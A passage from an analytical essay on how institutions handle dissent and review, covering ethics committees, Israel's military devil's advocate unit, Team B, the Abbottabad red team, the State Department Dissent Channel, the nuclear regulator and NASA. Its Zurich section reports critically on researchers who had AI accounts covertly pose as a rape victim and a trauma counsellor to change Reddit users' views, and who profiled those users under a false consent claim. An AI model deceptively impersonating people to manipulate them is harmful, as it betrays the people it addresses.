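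The critics could fairly answer that defenders can claim any size for an effect nobody measures. The 2017 revision offers a way to look for the effect, because it exempted more types of research and ended yearly reviews for many other studies. If review had been preventing harm in those studies, complaints and injuries should have risen afterwards. A rise would be hard to detect, since the studies carry little risk and nobody collects the figures systematically, but regulators would learn more from looking for one than from another survey of how boards work.

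### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Some boards can only advise. In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted four planned studies to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. One would test whether AI-written comments on the discussion site Reddit could change people's minds. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that such assessments are "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

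The researchers ran the experiment from November 2024 to March 2025 in r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the participants or the volunteer moderators about it, and the forum banned AI-written comments. Some of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate AI guessed users' age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The researchers falsely stated in its instructions that these users had given informed consent.

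When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers admitted breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they could not have done the study if people had known about the AI, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the researchers had found the AI three to six times more successful than humans at changing people's views.

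Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that as a member of the committee she would have checked that a study without consent carried only everyday risks, addressed a question that no other method could answer, and was likely to produce enough knowledge to justify it. In her view, the researchers should afterwards tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils.

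Hurst admitted that she was judging in hindsight and might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist. But the committee did not need to predict that, because it had told the researchers to follow the platform's rules, which would have ruled out the undisclosed AI comments. The committee had found a central problem seven months before the experiment began, and the researchers were free to ignore it.

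The university first defended the work. In a reply to the moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), it called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. The moderators said that the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments began.

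Even a power of veto might not have stopped the experiment, because it might have had little hold on someone who may no longer have worked at the university. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so it was no longer the university's responsibility (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo, because she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers.

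## Devil's advocates and red teams in military intelligence

Like the ethics committee in Zurich, objectors in military intelligence can usually advise but have no power to stop anyone. They criticize their service's estimates of what an enemy can do or intends to do, and commanders and ministers are free to ignore the criticism. Israel has employed such objectors for about fifty years, and some have described the work in unusual detail.

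### What Israel changed after 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Israel's Arab neighbours would not start a war they had no hope of winning. Zvi Zamir, the head of the foreign intelligence service Mossad, correctly warned the government, which did not heed him. After the war the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court.

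According to Roll's *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (2025), the Agranat Commission found that military intelligence's dominance over national estimates was a primary cause of the 1973 intelligence failure. The commission recommended an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the military, a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry and a new analysis unit in Mossad. It also recommended that military intelligence confine its research to military matters. Together, these changes would have given ministers several rival estimates, each from people with their own staff and superiors.

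Most of the recommendations did not become established practice. Zamir blamed military intelligence for refusing to change, and senior ministers for not wanting the prime minister to gain so much authority over intelligence.

Military intelligence created a small control department within its own ranks, evidently finding an internal critic easier to accept than outside competitors. Israelis know the department as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". In 2023 the Israeli military's publishing house, Maarachot, published a book about it called *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"). The book traces the department to the 1973 failure and groups it with other reforms inspired by the Agranat Commission, but Roll does not list a devil's advocate among the commission's main recommendations.

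People often confuse the department with the "tenth man" rule, which requires a tenth adviser to argue the opposite when the other nine agree. Maarachot notes that the rule appears in a zombie film, where a Mossad agent uses it to explain to Brad Pitt's character why Israel was ready for the epidemic. The department's staff choose which estimates to challenge, or challenge one at a decision-maker's request, without waiting for everyone else to agree.

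### How the department works

The department heads who appear in the book were colonels, while a brigadier general ran the research division whose work they criticized. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, reports that Tamir Hayman, a recent head of military intelligence, later decided to make the department a civilian body, but an Israeli television report in January 2024 still called its head an officer. The staff can search the service's reports and attend its debates, and their papers sometimes reach the prime minister's office. They have far better access than the surveillance court's outside advisers, but the department has no veto. According to the book, its effectiveness depended heavily on how much the head of military intelligence trusted the head of the department.

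The department can position itself in four ways, which Maarachot distinguishes as follows.

| Approach | Relation to the main estimate | What the department delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Ipcha Mistabra | Opposite | A complete case for the reverse conclusion |
| Shadow, or "Team A and Team B" | Parallel | Its own sincere estimate from the same intelligence |
| Alternative thinking | Different | New questions that analysts may have missed |
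| Peer review, or "red team" | Inside the existing argument | Comments on strong, weak and unclear points |

An *ipcha* paper begins with a short statement of the prevailing view. The writer then asserts the opposite and gathers every observation, assumption and argument that supports it, while ignoring the evidence against it. The writer does not have to believe the result. The book compares the writer to a lawyer who makes the best case for a client and leaves the decision to the judge. In an example from the book, which was published in the year of the Hamas attack, the prevailing estimate is that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting in the coming summer, and the *ipcha* paper would argue that it does.

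The first step is often the hardest, because analysts write estimates that nobody can contradict. Suppose they report that the likelihood of war has risen because of the risk of miscalculation. A reader cannot tell whether war is now likely or just less unlikely than before. The analysts can point out that they reported a rising risk if war breaks out, or claim that their warning made Israel more careful if it doesn't. Maarachot attributes such wording partly to the difficulty of the subject and partly to the fear of being wrong.

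The department also has to choose what to challenge and how often. If it keeps attacking one subject, the analysts stop believing it is objective, and if it writes about everything, each paper carries less weight. But if it publishes too little, people forget it exists. It faces a similar choice about whether to show analysts its papers before publication. A paper that appears without notice may startle people, but the analysts may then stop sharing what they know. Showing them a draft first makes the paper better informed but gives them a chance to talk the critic out of it.

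### The withdrawal from Lebanon

In the late 1990s Israel still occupied a strip of southern Lebanon, where the armed group Hezbollah was killing its soldiers. Military intelligence estimated that if Israel left without Syria's agreement, attacks would increase and move into Israel. In an *ipcha* paper issued on 27 March 1998, the control department predicted instead that attacks would fall significantly, at least for the next few years. It reasoned more from Hezbollah's and Syria's interests than from secret information. Both had wanted Israel out for years, and large attacks after a withdrawal might bring the Israeli army back.

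Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, who worked in the department and wrote a chapter of the book about it, recount that the service's leaders discussed the paper at several meetings and rejected it. A second paper, in May 1999, was also rejected. Opponents criticized the department for relying on hypotheses. But Ehud Barak, who became prime minister that year, was sympathetic to the papers, and they helped him in his deliberations. Israel withdrew from Lebanon in May 2000. Attacks along the border fell, and until 2006 Hezbollah concentrated most of its operations on one disputed area.

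Yossi Baidatz, a former head of the research division, called this the only great success in the department's history, but it was a qualified one. Barak had already told the army's chief of staff that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000 with or without an agreement with Syria, so the papers supported a decision he might well have made anyway. They did not change the estimate of their writers' own service. The 1999 paper also went too far in predicting that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border, since the group abducted soldiers there in October 2000. The account also comes from the objectors themselves, a caveat given in the book.

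In March 2000, a captain named Liat Levi drafted the research division's own *ipcha* paper. The head of military intelligence asked her what she actually thought. She expected few attacks after a withdrawal, but not "peace and quiet". His question suggests that he, like the participants in Nemeth's experiments, cared whether an objector was sincere.

Analysts could also circulate a signed "personal opinion" that disagreed with the official estimate. Kashi had done so in 1999, before he took over the control department. According to Even and his colleagues, no analyst in the research division did the same before the withdrawal, and nobody at working level openly supported the department's view. If any privately agreed, having an official dissenter did not encourage them to say so.

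### The letter about the missile

In April 2003 Kashi was teaching a course for naval intelligence officers, who asked him for an example of reasoning from a hypothesis. They settled on the question of whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit Israeli ships. The accepted answer was that it had only artillery it could fire towards the sea.

Kashi asked the class whether Iran had a suitable weapon to supply, and it did, because it made coastal missiles. He then asked whether Iran would refuse to hand them over, which seemed unlikely because it had already given Hezbollah attack drones and rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. When he asked whether Hezbollah would turn the missiles down, the class laughed. He concluded that Israel had either failed to collect evidence of the missiles or misunderstood the evidence it had.

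He went back to his office, searched the databases and found several reports that Hezbollah had coastal missiles. Some of the reports pointed to a model called the C-802. The next day he wrote to the navy's intelligence research department, but he got no reply and did not write again. He put the question in a file of unsolved problems and checked it every month, but found nothing new.

On 14 July 2006, two days into a war with Hezbollah, a missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four of its crew. Officials then discovered that naval intelligence had drafted a reply to Kashi in July 2003 but never sent it. In the draft, naval intelligence acknowledged the reports but argued that Iran had no reason to give a sophisticated missile to a non-state terrorist organization.

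Under a duty to answer, that draft would have gone to Kashi, who could have pointed to the weapons Iran had already supplied. The estimate might still have been no better, since the navy could have held to its view. But the disagreement would have been about a specific claim about Iran, which both sides could have tested against the evidence.

A record of dissent is of little use unless the institution routinely consults it. The inquiry after the attack also nearly overlooked Kashi's objection. Its investigators blamed a lack of intelligence about the missiles without interviewing him. He learned by chance of the meeting where they were to present their findings, asked to attend and told the chief of staff about his letter. The military then redid that part of the inquiry.

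In the book's next case, the control department contributed little to the discovery that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. The theory came from analysts in the ordinary nuclear research branch, who knew the subject best. They sincerely believed it and kept to it despite scorn and opposition.

### September 2023

By 2023 Israeli military intelligence believed that Israel had deterred Hamas, which governed Gaza, and that Hamas wanted quiet. Its head, Aharon Haliva, said at a conference in May that Hamas had concluded from the last war that clashing with Israel did not serve its interests. Haliva had also supported the publication of the book about the devil's advocate and given its authors a prize for creative thinking.

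The head of the control department disputed this view four times in one week. He sent notes on 21 and 26 September, also spoke on the 26th at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment, and repeated his argument the next day at a weekly debate in front of Haliva. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. On 7 October Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing nearly 1,200 people and abducting about 250.

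This account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December. The Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 obtained the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarized it. The officer wrote it after the disaster, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a reason to show that they had seen it coming. His claim is at least specific, since he gave dates and said the notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government.

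As quoted, the warning named no date, place or plan. A "confrontation" could have meant a few days of rocket fire, which Israel had been through many times. A minister who accepted the argument would not have known what to do on 7 October in particular.

Other officers had evidence of how Hamas might attack. Stein, in *Bringing Politics Back In*, describes how military intelligence obtained a Hamas attack plan, "Jericho Walls", in April 2022. The plan began with rockets, drone strikes on the border cameras and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles. Intelligence chiefs judged it beyond Hamas's abilities, and it did not reach the defence minister or the prime minister. On 19 September 2023, two days before the first note, intelligence officers in the division guarding Gaza circulated a report that Hamas was practising raids and hostage-taking. The published parts of the letter do not mention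 the plan, and there is no sign that anyone connected this evidence with the control department's theory about why Hamas would act.

### Why the warnings had no effect

The military published parts of its own review in early 2025. According to Roll's summary, the military attributed the failure to the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas and that Hamas's leader wanted quiet. Officers had contradictory evidence, even in the last hours, but did not use it to question that belief. This account describes the failure but does not fully explain it, because the control department was responsible for questioning the belief.

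The department may have been too small. INSS reports a concern that the intelligence effort had far outgrown it, leaving its staff unable to read enough of the material or match the analysts' technical skills. That could explain why the warnings lacked detail, but not why leaders ignored them, since by the officer's account the notes reached the right people and he put his case to Haliva in person.

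Another possibility is that leaders discounted the warnings because they expected the department to disagree. Nickerson's ratio shows why this can be reasonable. If an objector challenges every estimate, an objection is equally likely whether the estimate is right or wrong, so the objection itself is not evidence against the estimate, though the arguments behind it may be.

A more selective objector does better. Suppose the main estimate is wrong one time in 20, and the department objects to 80% of the wrong estimates and 20% of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that the estimate is wrong from 5% to about 17%, which is a large increase when the danger is a surprise attack. But about five out of six objections will still be mistaken, and people who remember the mistakes may stop listening. People also get used to warnings, as Even and his colleagues observed.

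They think it is a mistake to judge the department by how often it is right, because if it were right more often than the research division, the military should replace the division with it. They think a few correct warnings are enough to justify its small cost. This argument is sound but incomplete. A correct warning is useful only if it changes what someone does, and the missile letter did not change what anyone did.

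Typecasting was probably not the main reason for the 2023 failure, because senior officers also dismissed people whose job was not to disagree. Young women who watched the border on screens reported that Hamas was training against a replica of an Israeli observation post. A noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely followed the Jericho Walls plan. Their dissent was sincere and they had seen the evidence themselves, but they were junior.

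The leaders' shared belief explains more of this. Stein argues that it suited the politicians as well as the generals. Benjamin Netanyahu's government saw Hamas's rule in Gaza as useful because it weakened the Palestinian Authority and made a Palestinian state less likely, and his coalition partners cared most about the West Bank. They had no incentive to ask whether Hamas was really quiet. When intelligence chiefs warned that summer that Israel's enemies saw its internal divisions as weakness, Netanyahu discounted that warning too.

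The department's history fits this argument. In 1999 its papers on Lebanon contradicted the intelligence service but supported the prime minister's plans, and he read them with interest. In 2023 its notes contradicted both the service and the prime minister. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that objectors do best when their objection is already useful to someone powerful.

Timing may also have hurt the warnings. If press reports that Stein cites are right, the second note arrived the day after an apparent false alarm. The army had reportedly sent extra battalions to the Gaza border around Yom Kippur, on 24 and 25 September, because some officers expected a limited attack. None came, and commanders grew more confident that Hamas was afraid of them. The army denies that it received any such warnings.

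Rival agencies, the Agranat Commission's preferred remedy, did not protect Israel in 2023 either. Military intelligence shared responsibility for analysing Gaza with the domestic security service, Shin Bet, which also misread the signs. Having two agencies helps little when both start from the same assumption. Roll adds that in 2023 no senior figures promoted a different view for months, as some had before the 1973 war. The control department's campaign lasted a week, as far as anyone has reported.

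Stein concludes that no organizational change can remove the political causes of surprise, which may be right about a prime minister's priorities. Still, nobody was required to answer the notes of September 2023. In a written reply, the officers would have had to set out the evidence that Israel had deterred Hamas, and perhaps explain away the training exercises and the captured plan. Their explanation might have been poor, as the navy's was in 2003, but somebody above them could have read it.

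### Team B

The United States tried a different kind of objector in 1976, when CIA director George H. W. Bush let three panels of outsiders examine the secret evidence on the Soviet Union and write competing estimates. A board of outside advisers to President Ford had urged him to do so. The CIA had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s, and conservative critics thought it was still too relaxed about the Soviet threat. Two of the panels covered missile accuracy and air defence. The third, on Soviet strategic aims, is the one people usually mean by Team B.

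The panel's chairman was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator. The organizers chose people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did, so the panel's dissent was sincere. It also had the prestige, outside careers and powerful friends that the control department in Israel lacked.

Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It argued that the Soviets were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win such a war. Its criticism of the CIA's assumption had some merit, since Warsaw Pact plans that became public after the Cold War show that Soviet officers prepared to fight with nuclear weapons.

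Team B's specific claims held up badly. The panel predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. It also underestimated how much a weak economy limited Soviet arms spending. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst, examined the record after the government released it and concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had been wrong.

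The CIA's own estimates from the period also turned out too high, because they exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces, so Team B was arguing for a change in the wrong direction. Nobody had appointed a panel to argue that the threat was smaller than the CIA believed, so the exercise had only one of the two advocates that Dewatripont and Tirole's model requires. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized Team B in 1978 for representing only one segment of opinion.

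Team B delivered a separate report, and the two sides did not produce a joint account of where they differed and what evidence might settle the disagreement. Team B's conclusions soon leaked to the press, and politicians could then pick the estimate they preferred.

### The compound in Abbottabad

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It had followed a courier there but had no photograph or recording of bin Laden himself. The United States had invaded Iraq eight years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist, and President Obama now had to decide whether to attack the compound on circumstantial evidence.

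Shortly before the decision to raid Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout, Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a small red team review the evidence again. It looked for other explanations, such as a different fugitive or a house that bin Laden had already left. Its members thought bin Laden was less likely to be there than the CIA's main team did, and the lowest estimate was about 40%. The CIA's lead analyst put the chance at about 95%, several others near 80%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, at 60%.

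Obama asked why the numbers differed so much. Morell said everyone had the same intelligence but different experiences. Analysts who had spent recent years successfully tracking al-Qaeda were confident, while those who remembered the mistake over Iraq were wary. Leiter pointed out that even 40% was far better than anything the United States had in the previous ten years.

Obama told his advisers that the odds were about 50–50 and that he would have to decide on that basis. He later told the journalist Mark Bowden that the percentages had disguised uncertainty rather than giving him more useful information. His figure was too pessimistic as an average, since the mean of 95, 80, 60 and 40 is about 69. But averaging works best when each person has separate evidence, and these people had all read the same files.

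President Obama ordered a helicopter raid instead of bombing the compound, partly because soldiers on the ground could confirm who was there. American forces killed bin Laden in the house on 2 May, local time. This outcome does not prove the red team wrong, because events with a 40% chance happen often. It also doesn't show that the red team changed the decision, since the president already had Morell's doubts. The review did give him some assurance that a fresh look had found no better explanation.

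The red team's estimate was harder to set aside than the Israeli notes because it addressed the same question as the CIA's estimate, on the same scale, before someone had to make a decision. The difference between 40% and 95% was obvious, and the president asked for the reason. In Israel, one document said that Hamas was deterred and another said that it would soon start a confrontation. As far as anyone has reported, neither gave a probability or a date by which it would prove wrong, so a minister could receive both and carry on as before.

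An institution could require its analysts to reconcile an estimate with a dissent from it. Both sides would state a probability for the same event, then explain in writing why their numbers differ. This goes further than hearing the objector out, but it should not require compromise. If the CIA had moved its estimate halfway toward Team B's, an estimate that was already too high would have become worse. Explaining the difference would have shown that Team B's figure of 500 bombers was a forecast and that its claim about a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound was a guess.

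## The State Department's Dissent Channel and other formal routes for staff to object

Kashi's letter about the missile went unanswered because no rule required the Israeli navy to reply. The US State Department has had such a rule since 1972 for staff who object to a policy through its Dissent Channel, a formal procedure for sincere dissent.

### How staff won a right to a reply

The channel grew out of the Vietnam War. Thirty-nine Foreign Service officers died in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia between 1965 and 1975, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel. Younger officers wanted a way to challenge the policy. In 1970 a group of officers signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked, and President Nixon telephoned a senior official in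 the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers. The signers, who numbered more than 50 according to Berndt and Holzer but 20 according to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2011), kept their jobs.

In February 1971 the State Department told officers that they could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty", but not whom to send it to or what would happen next. In November it issued instructions that emphasized keeping dissent in-house, at least at first. The head of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that nobody had to act on a dissent. In April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and made one office responsible for replying, as staff had insisted.

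### The rules

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, sets out how staff can formally dissent. Any American employee of the department or the US Agency for International Development (USAID) may send a message, but contractors, retirees and foreign staff may not. The message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy. Writers should try the ordinary channels first, but they don't need anyone's approval, and ambassadors must promptly transmit even messages they disagree with.

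A Dissent Channel message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that works directly for the secretary. The staff sends copies to the secretary, three other senior officials and the head of the Open Forum. The director of Policy Planning must acknowledge the message within two working days and should normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The head of the Open Forum must clear the reply, so someone outside the secretary's office can reject an empty one.

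The chapter forbids any penalty for using the channel. Supervisors may not mention it unfavourably in an evaluation, and the Inspector General investigates complaints. Anyone who retaliates, or who reveals a message or its author to unauthorized people, can face discipline up to dismissal.

This falls short of a duty to answer, because the policy can go ahead while the writer waits up to 12 weeks for a reply. The chapter provides no appeal against an unconvincing reply, and the office that drafts replies belongs to the secretary whose policy the writer is criticizing.

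### Four messages

In the spring of 1971 the Pakistani army was killing civilians in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Staff at the US consulate in Dhaka sent a telegram urging Washington to act against what they called genocide, and Archer Blood, the consul general, authorized it. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) counts 20 staff behind the telegram, while Berndt and Holzer count seven. Nixon was friendly with Pakistan's president and wanted Pakistan's support for his China policy, so he did not change course. His administration pressed Secretary of State William Rogers to recall Blood to Washington.

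Blood's staff had no right to a reply because the formal channel was not created until a year later. The promise that dissenters would not be penalized was about six weeks old when they sent the telegram, but Blood still lost his post. The telegram predicted that a new nation would emerge, and Bangladesh became independent that December.

In 2016, 51 diplomats signed a memo calling for military strikes on the Syrian government because they thought strikes would force it to negotiate seriously. The memo leaked, and Secretary of State John Kerry met some of the signers within days, which is more than the manual requires. President Obama did not order the strikes. The channel goes only as high as the secretary of state, and this decision was the president's.

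In January 2017 President Trump suspended entry to the United States for people from seven mainly Muslim countries. Nearly 1,000 employees reportedly signed a dissent message against the order. Before any reply was due, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that officials who objected should "either get with the program or they can go". Trump replaced the order in March, but only after courts had blocked it. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that this message, the Syria memo or Blood's telegram had shifted policy.

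The Kabul cable is the hardest of the four to judge. In July 2021 embassy staff, 23 of them according to press reports, sent a cable warning about the coming American withdrawal. The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith*, which relies on second-hand accounts, says it warned that the Afghan government could fall. Other reports at the time said it urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August, less than 30 working days after the cable was sent, so a reply could have met the deadline and still come too late to be useful.

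Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that he had factored what he "read and heard" into his thinking and actions. On 14 July, the day after the date on the cable, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but officials must have begun planning the flights earlier. The cable may have added urgency, but the people who wrote it and the planners could have been reading the same bad news.

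### How often messages change policy

Dissent messages are rare. Berndt and Holzer report that the department's retired files hold 404 of them. The average between 1972 and 2017 was almost nine a year, and the record was 33 in 1977. The department employed about 25,000 Foreign Service and civil service staff in 2017, so the average equals roughly one message a year for every 2,800 people.

No published study appears to have measured how often these messages succeed. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) judged that only a handful had affected policy, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that they "may rarely impact foreign policy". The one apparent success the Service cites is a leaked 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to prompt the Dayton peace accords. But the accords came in 1995, after three more years of war and a change of president.

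Berndt and Holzer are more positive, writing that dissents have prompted policy reviews, changed timetables and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. The recent examples remain classified, so readers cannot check them, and Holzer has an interest in the reputation of a channel she helped to run.

The pessimists also rely on a poor sample, because they know only the few messages that became public, and people are most likely to leak a message about a policy that the president has already announced and defended. Most dissents are probably more like one that *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) describes, in which an officer in Geneva complained that opposing every new item of United Nations spending was often counterproductive. An assistant secretary could relax such a rule without any outsider hearing of it.

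In 2018 the State Department declassified many of the Dissent Channel messages that were at least 35 years old, together with the replies. For each message, a historian could note what the writer recommended, whether the reply addressed it, and what the department did over the following year. This would show how often dissenters got what they asked for, though it would not prove that their messages caused the changes.

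### Keeping a record and keeping a job

A dissent message that doesn't change policy may still leave a record. The released files include criticism of American policy towards Mobutu's Zaire and the Ríos Montt government in Guatemala, some of which Berndt and Holzer call prescient. One early writer complained that the government had taken no steps to discipline a military unit over the My Lai massacre. These records help historians, but the department does not appear to check later which writers were right, so the records are of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular dissenter in future.

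The channel also lets employees object to a policy without resigning. The State Department tells recruits that employees must defend policy in public whatever their reservations, that they can dissent internally, and that they can consider resigning if they cannot defend it. Without the channel, someone with a serious objection would be closer to having to choose between staying silent and leaving.

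Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John H. Brown sent messages of dissent over the Iraq War and then resigned. Keith Mines also sent one, but the Congressional Research Service does not list him among those who resigned. More than 20 years later, he signed a letter to The Foreign Service Journal (2026) as a retired senior officer. His is only one case, but it shows that a dissenter could stay and reach the senior ranks.

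### Is it a safety valve?

The historian Hannah Gurman argues that the channel let the department formally encourage dissent while "deflating the most serious threat posed by internal dissenters", which was that they would publicly repudiate a policy. This resembles Thomson's complaint about George Ball, whose colleagues listened to him and then carried on.

The history supports her account of the motive. Management wanted to keep dissent in-house after the Cambodia letter leaked, and the Nixon administration told reporters that the channel would give ordinary diplomats more influence. If the aim was to contain dissent, the channel has often failed when the stakes were highest. The three Iraq dissenters resigned anyway, and the Syria and travel-ban memos both reached the press.

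The channel may still absorb smaller objections. A diplomat who gets a courteous reply about sanctions policy might let the matter drop, and nobody would count that as a resignation or a leak prevented. Gurman is right if the reply only thanks the diplomat for their views, but this is fine if it gives good reasons, because the diplomat has then learned something.

### Leaks and demands from Congress

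The department has argued that publishing dissents would make staff less willing to write them. Confidentiality also protects the secretary of state, who can concede a point more easily in private than after it has appeared in a newspaper.

A dissent message shared among several hundred people is hard to keep secret. The Congressional Research Service notes that employees gathered signatures for the travel-ban message electronically, which made confidentiality hard to maintain. More signatures show how widely staff share an objection, but they also turn a private argument into something like a petition.

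The Kabul cable raised a separate problem because Congress wanted it as evidence. In 2023 Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, threatened to hold Blinken in contempt unless he provided access to it. Blinken eventually let committee members read a version without the signers' names. The American Conservative called this a breach of faith with diplomats. But Congress had a legitimate reason to find out whether the administration had ignored a warning, and removing the names protected the signers from the most obvious danger.

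There are no published yearly figures for Dissent Channel messages after 2017, so outsiders can't tell whether the leaks or the concession to McCaul discouraged staff from writing them. Another mass dissent still took place two years later.

### The channel in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 more than 700 employees signed a cable asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable Urging Rubio to Stop Killing USAID* reported that someone had shared the cable with the press. The administration closed the agency anyway and moved its remaining work into the State Department.

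The diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), later gave an award to staff behind a dissent on USAID, probably the same cable. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which the union publishes, credited the dissent with prompting inquiries in Congress. One winner, Andrea Capellán, said the secretary of state had publicly denied that the cable existed. If she is right, the denial was worse for the signers than a rejection, because it gave them no reasons to answer. Another winner, Eric Burkett, told the journal he was proud of opposing the closure, even though the effort seemed to have achieved nothing.

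The channel remains in the State Department's written rules. The department's *Post Organization* (2026), a manual chapter revised in April, still says that staff abroad may use it without penalty. But the department can rewrite the manual that provides these protections. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that AFSA has filed complaints about other changes the department made unilaterally.

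No public evidence shows that the department fired anyone for sending a dissent message, but many diplomats are afraid to disagree. The Independent's *US diplomats 'fear' telling the Trump administration hard truths amid firings* reported that the American Foreign Service Association emailed diplomats in August 2025 to warn that any statement, "even if offered discreetly", could be used against them. The department replied that it values candid insights.

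Job losses have made the fear of reprisal more credible. Hansler (2026) reported in *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out* that the department finished dismissing nearly 250 Foreign Service officers that May, having begun in July 2025. AFSA estimates that about 2,000 officers left during 2025. The layoffs removed entire offices, so they do not look like punishment of particular dissenters, and the department says they eliminated redundant positions. Still, a ban on reprisals does little to reassure staff who could lose their jobs in a reorganization.

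Jeremy Lewin, who directed Policy Planning, the office that answers dissents, left in late October 2026. Hindustan Times' *State Department legal adviser latest among high-level departures before Democrats take control of Congress* says the department removed him after internal criticism that he had overstepped his role, while International Business Times UK's *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026) reports that he denied being fired. Lewin had helped to dismantle USAID before he took that job. If the office still manages the channel, as it did under Blinken, an employee who objected to USAID's closure during his tenure would have sent the objection to one of the people who carried out the closure.

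### The nuclear regulator's differing opinions

The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* (2020) compared dissent channels at six federal agencies and found that some only report a disagreement while others try to resolve it. It also found few public successes and many employees who considered the channels a waste of time.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, tries to resolve staff objections. An employee who disagrees with an agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers appoint a panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision, choosing one member from names the employee suggests. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report. A senior manager then makes a decision and gives reasons for it. The employee can appeal the decision to a more senior official.

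The commission also has a procedure for objecting earlier. Employees can refuse to concur with a draft document and explain why, and the managers responsible must respond in writing before issuing it.

Michael Peck used the first procedure in 2013. He had been the commission's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, and geologists had recently identified another earthquake fault nearby. Peck argued that the plant was operating outside the terms of its licence and should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking nearby faults might produce. The panel disagreed and accepted the commission's view that the owner had already shown that the plant could survive a stronger earthquake on a different fault. Peck appealed and lost in September 2014.

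He did not change the decision, but he got an answer to his actual argument, and outsiders could read both sides once the commission released the documents. The dispute was about what the licence required and how hard the ground might shake, which a panel of engineers can examine. A panel would have found it much harder to judge whether air strikes would bring Syria's government to the negotiating table.

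### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email warning of possible grave hazards but never sent it to the managers. Being free to object was not enough, as Schlesinger had found over the Bay of Pigs.

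The accident investigators wanted technical experts who did not depend on the shuttle programme for their authority or budget. NASA gave its engineering and safety officials a chain of command separate from that of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. It also introduced a formal dissent process, in which people who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or ask more senior managers to review it.

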